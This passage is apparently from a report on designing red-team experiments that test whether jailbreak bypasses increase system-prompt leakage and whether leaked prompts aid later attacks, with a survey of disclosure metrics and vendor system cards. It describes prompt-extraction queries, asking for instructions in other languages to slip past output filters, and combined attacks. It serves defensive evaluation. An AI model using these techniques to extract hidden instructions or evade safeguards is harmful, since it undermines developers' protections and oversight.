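The four conditions should differ only in whether they include the bypass and the extraction query. The model version, system prompt, tools and guardrails should stay the same. A bypass is often long, so messages without one should contain harmless text of similar length. Otherwise, length alone could explain the result.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's configuration can affect its refusals. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested whether the model would refuse requests about evading biological screening. An early variant with its system-level classifiers turned off rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that always refused, as the variants with full production safeguards had throughout. A tester who ran the bypass on one variant and the control on another could mistake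 the difference between variants for an effect of the bypass.

Each condition also needs the same number of attempts. If an extraction query works 10% of the time, three independent attempts will produce at least one leak about 27% of the time. A combined attack with three attempts would therefore look much better than a plain query with one, even if the bypass did nothing. When a combined attack takes two messages, the control should also get two, with a harmless first message.

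The number of trials determines how small an effect the test can detect. With $n$ independent trials in each condition, the standard error of the interaction is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where the sum covers the four disclosure rates. For the rates in the example, 100 trials per condition give a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, and 400 trials give about 6. Repeating one attack on one system prompt 400 times would show only how well that attack works on that prompt. It is better to use many system prompts and attacks, and to run each system prompt in all four conditions.

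Testing combined attacks doesn't require new ones. Wang and colleagues designed the Raccoon benchmark to compare single attacks with combinations, so a tester could start with its attacks and add the plain requests and bypass-only messages it lacks. Tests should use invented secrets and run only on systems the tester owns or has permission to test.

### Testing whether a leak helps

Whether disclosure makes later bypasses easier is a separate question, and it needs its own experiment. Here the tester varies what attackers know and measures how often they get past a refusal. The tester would randomly assign attackers to four groups:

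- attackers with no information about the system prompt
- attackers with a description that any outsider could write after using the assistant
- attackers with the real system prompt
- attackers with a plausible but false system prompt

All groups should get the same number of attempts. Comparing the real prompt with the outsider's description shows what the leak adds to what attackers could have guessed. The GPT-4V study lacked this comparison. The false prompt shows whether attackers do better just because they have some text to work from, or do worse because the text misleads them.

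The tester should give attackers the real prompt instead of asking them to extract it. Attackers who extracted it would probably be more skilled than those who failed, so they might also be better at jailbreaking without it.

The experiment should test refusals that come from the system prompt and refusals that come from safety training. For the shop assistant, one task could be to obtain a discount that the system prompt forbids, and another could use requests from an existing test set that safety training should make the model refuse. If the attackers are AI models, the tester should also report how often they refused to write an attack, since such refusals may have made Uber's guardrail look stronger than it was.

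### Deciding what counts as disclosure

The best way to measure disclosure depends on what the developer wants to protect. Each of the five common measures misses some leaks, and most can count an invented prompt as a real one.

| Measure | What counts as a leak | What it can miss | What it can wrongly count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Every sentence of the prompt appears unchanged | Paraphrases, translations, partial leaks and trivial changes | Very little, unless the prompt is short and generic |
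| Text overlap | Enough of the prompt's words appear in the right order | Paraphrases, translations and short but important details | Inventions that use stock phrases |
| Semantic similarity | The reply's meaning scores close enough to the prompt's | A leaked password or number in a long reply | Inventions on the right topic |
| Judge model | Another language model decides that the reply reveals the prompt | Leaks that the judge doesn't recognise | Inventions that sound convincing |
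| Planted random code | The code appears in the reply | Leaks of everything except the code, and altered or encoded copies | Almost nothing |

#### Copied text

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their exact-match measure fails if the model changes only the capitalisation or spacing. They check each sentence separately because models often add a friendly opening or number the lines, which would break a match with the whole prompt. Their looser measure of overlap allows for more small changes, but it can't detect a translated prompt.

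They ran into this problem when they tested commercial chatbots. To get past possible output filters, they asked for the instructions in other languages and translated the replies back into English. They treated agreement between the results as a sign that the text was real. For Claude 3, they could compare a reply with a version of the prompt that was already public. The date in the extracted text was March 13, 2024, while the public copy was from March 4. A strict comparison could fail just because an application fills in the date automatically.

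#### Similar meaning

To compute a semantic similarity score, evaluators usually convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the lists. The score can detect paraphrases, but it may also be high for a reply that gets an important rule wrong. For example, "staff get a discount on orders over ten items" and "staff get no discount on orders over ten items" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

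The score also needs a baseline, because even replies written without the system prompt scored fairly high in the PromptKeeper tests. A tester can set this baseline by comparing each reply with other system prompts for the same kind of application. If a reply is no closer to the real prompt than to the others, the score is poor evidence of a leak.

#### Judge models

A judge model can recognise a paraphrase or translation and explain its decision, but it makes mistakes. In its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI traced some of one version's apparent jailbreak failures to problems with the grader. Serpa and colleagues advise against using a language model as the only judge of any outcome that matters.

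Judging errors can create a false interaction. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of invented prompts as real, and adding a bypass increases the share of replies that contain an invention from 10% to 60%. The measured disclosure rate would rise by 10 points even if nothing leaked. This concern is realistic because the jailbreaks in the early email study got ChatGPT to give many more addresses, some of which were wrong. Evaluators should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions from every condition.

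#### Planted codes and facts

A planted code largely avoids the problem of invented prompts. A 16-character code made of digits and upper- and lower-case letters has $62^{16}$, or about $5 \times 10^{28}$, possible values, so a model will almost never produce the right one by chance. The software Serpa and colleagues built for their audit also hid the code from the attacking agent, which prevents false successes where the attacker mentions the code and the target repeats it.

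Using a new code in each trial would make the result more reliable, because the code couldn't come from an earlier conversation. Before looking for the code, the tester should remove spaces and stray formatting from the reply.

The main weakness is that a model might withhold the code but reveal everything else. A developer who cares about business rules could also plant several unusual facts, such as a discount that starts at 37 items or a special price for a customer with an invented name. The tester would count how many appear in the reply, in any wording or language. An attacker is unlikely to guess several such facts, and they survive paraphrasing better than a sentence does.

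#### When the true prompt is unknown

Testers can plant a code only if they control the system prompt. For other systems, Zhang and colleagues' estimator can roughly predict how much of the true prompt an extraction contains, based partly on how well it agrees with other extractions. They trained the estimator on 16,000 extractions from known prompts. Its high-confidence estimates were right more than 90% of the time for most of the models shown and 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B, a small open model. It could still be wrong if a model repeatedly produces the same false prompt.

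Another of their experiments suggests a way to measure how useful an extracted prompt is. They gave their best guess at a service's prompt to six candidate models and compared each model's answers with the service's. Choosing the model with the most similar answers identified the right one for 71.7% of 60 test services, compared with about 17% for random guessing. A tester who already knows the model could use a similar comparison to check whether a paraphrased prompt is good enough to copy the application.

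### Attackers, attempts and false alarms

A fixed list of attacks is easy to run and repeat, but it mostly measures how well a system handles those attacks. Zhang and colleagues used five handwritten queries and 100 paraphrases, and they describe their results as a lower bound on what a dedicated attacker could achieve.

An adaptive attacker gives a more realistic result but makes the four-condition test harder to control, because an attacker meant to use only extraction queries may add bypasses when those queries fail. The tester needs to define which techniques each condition allows, record every message and check that the attacker followed the rules.

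Attackers should also have the same information in all four conditions. A developer could then repeat the whole test with better-informed attackers, as Uber did for its guardrail. If protection disappears once attackers have the exact rules, the defence depends on keeping those rules secret.

The tester should develop attacks and defences on one set of system prompts and report results on another. Otherwise, a method may look effective because someone tuned it to the test. Holding back whole attack families also helps, since a detector might recognise new examples of an old attack but miss a new kind. When Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard this way, it still caught 99.98% of the messages from unfamiliar families on average, though the families may have shared features that a newer attack would lack.

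A study's conclusion can also depend on how it summarises its attempts. For one version of GPT-3.5 without a defence, Raccoon's best single attack succeeded 84% of the time, which is the success rate for an attacker who already knows to use it. The best attacks in each category averaged 32%, and only 7% of the categories contained an attack that worked more than half the time.

Every test should also include legitimate requests, because an assistant that refused everything would never leak its prompt. The most useful legitimate requests are those that resemble attacks, such as questions about whether a discount applies, what the assistant can do, or how to say something in French.

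OpenAI reported scores for both security and unnecessary refusals when it trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to follow the instruction hierarchy more closely. The score for handling conflicts between system and user instructions rose from 0.84 to 0.95. On two tests for unnecessary refusals, where higher scores are better, the model improved from 0.79 to 1.00 on one and fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on the other. Its preference score also fell from 0.46 to 0.40, a possible drawback that the security scores alone would not have shown.

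### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety reports, called system cards, with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) tests jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. Its robustness results include no score for prompt disclosure and no joint test.

The closest thing to a disclosure test measures how well the model resists users who try to override system or developer instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of the time. These attempts could include requests to ignore a secrecy rule, but the card doesn't give the number that did. A score this high also leaves almost no room to compare one attack with another, so a combined test would need harder attacks.

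OpenAI tests for jailbreaks with a fixed set of attacks and, separately, with adaptive attackers who hold longer conversations. Astra passes the adaptive test only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts the attacker is allowed. It did better than earlier models on both tests.

But the fixed set probably exaggerates Astra's advantage. OpenAI's automated attackers generated it to break earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this. It took half of the attacks from an attacker it had not used to produce training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise them.

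The prompt injection results show how much the number of attempts matters. In OpenAI's own tests of instructions hidden in outside content, resistance averaged over individual queries rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The security company Gray Swan used 1,810 selected attacks to estimate the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, which was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

An attack that succeeds on 0.21% of queries would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 3% of the time. The number of attempts therefore explains part of the gap between OpenAI's result and Gray Swan's 8.5%. The rest probably comes from differences in the attacks and scenarios.

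These scores can't be combined to estimate how often an attacker would succeed at both a jailbreak and an injection. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the main model without its production safeguards, while Gray Swan tested a version with safeguards enabled. Multiplying the two rates would therefore not give the combined success rate for either version, even if the two outcomes were independent.

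OpenAI's later cards seem to follow a similar approach. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, again has separate sections for jailbreaks and prompt injection. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI changed when the GPT-6.2 models, released in November, refuse high-risk requests after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. That decline is a good reason to repeat a combined test for every release.

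Anthropic also separates harmful requests from prompt injection. In its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model was its most robust yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. The card for version 5.2 covers harmlessness in one chapter and prompt injection under agentic safety, according to the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

The Mythos 5.1 card reports that when Anthropic tested the model on claude.ai, safety instructions in the system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests. Those refusals therefore depended on both training and text that an attacker could read. To test whether reading the instructions helps attackers get around them, Anthropic could compare attacking models that are given the prompt with ones that aren't. However, Anthropic already publishes much of that prompt, so models in the second group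 might know some of the rules from an earlier version in their training data.
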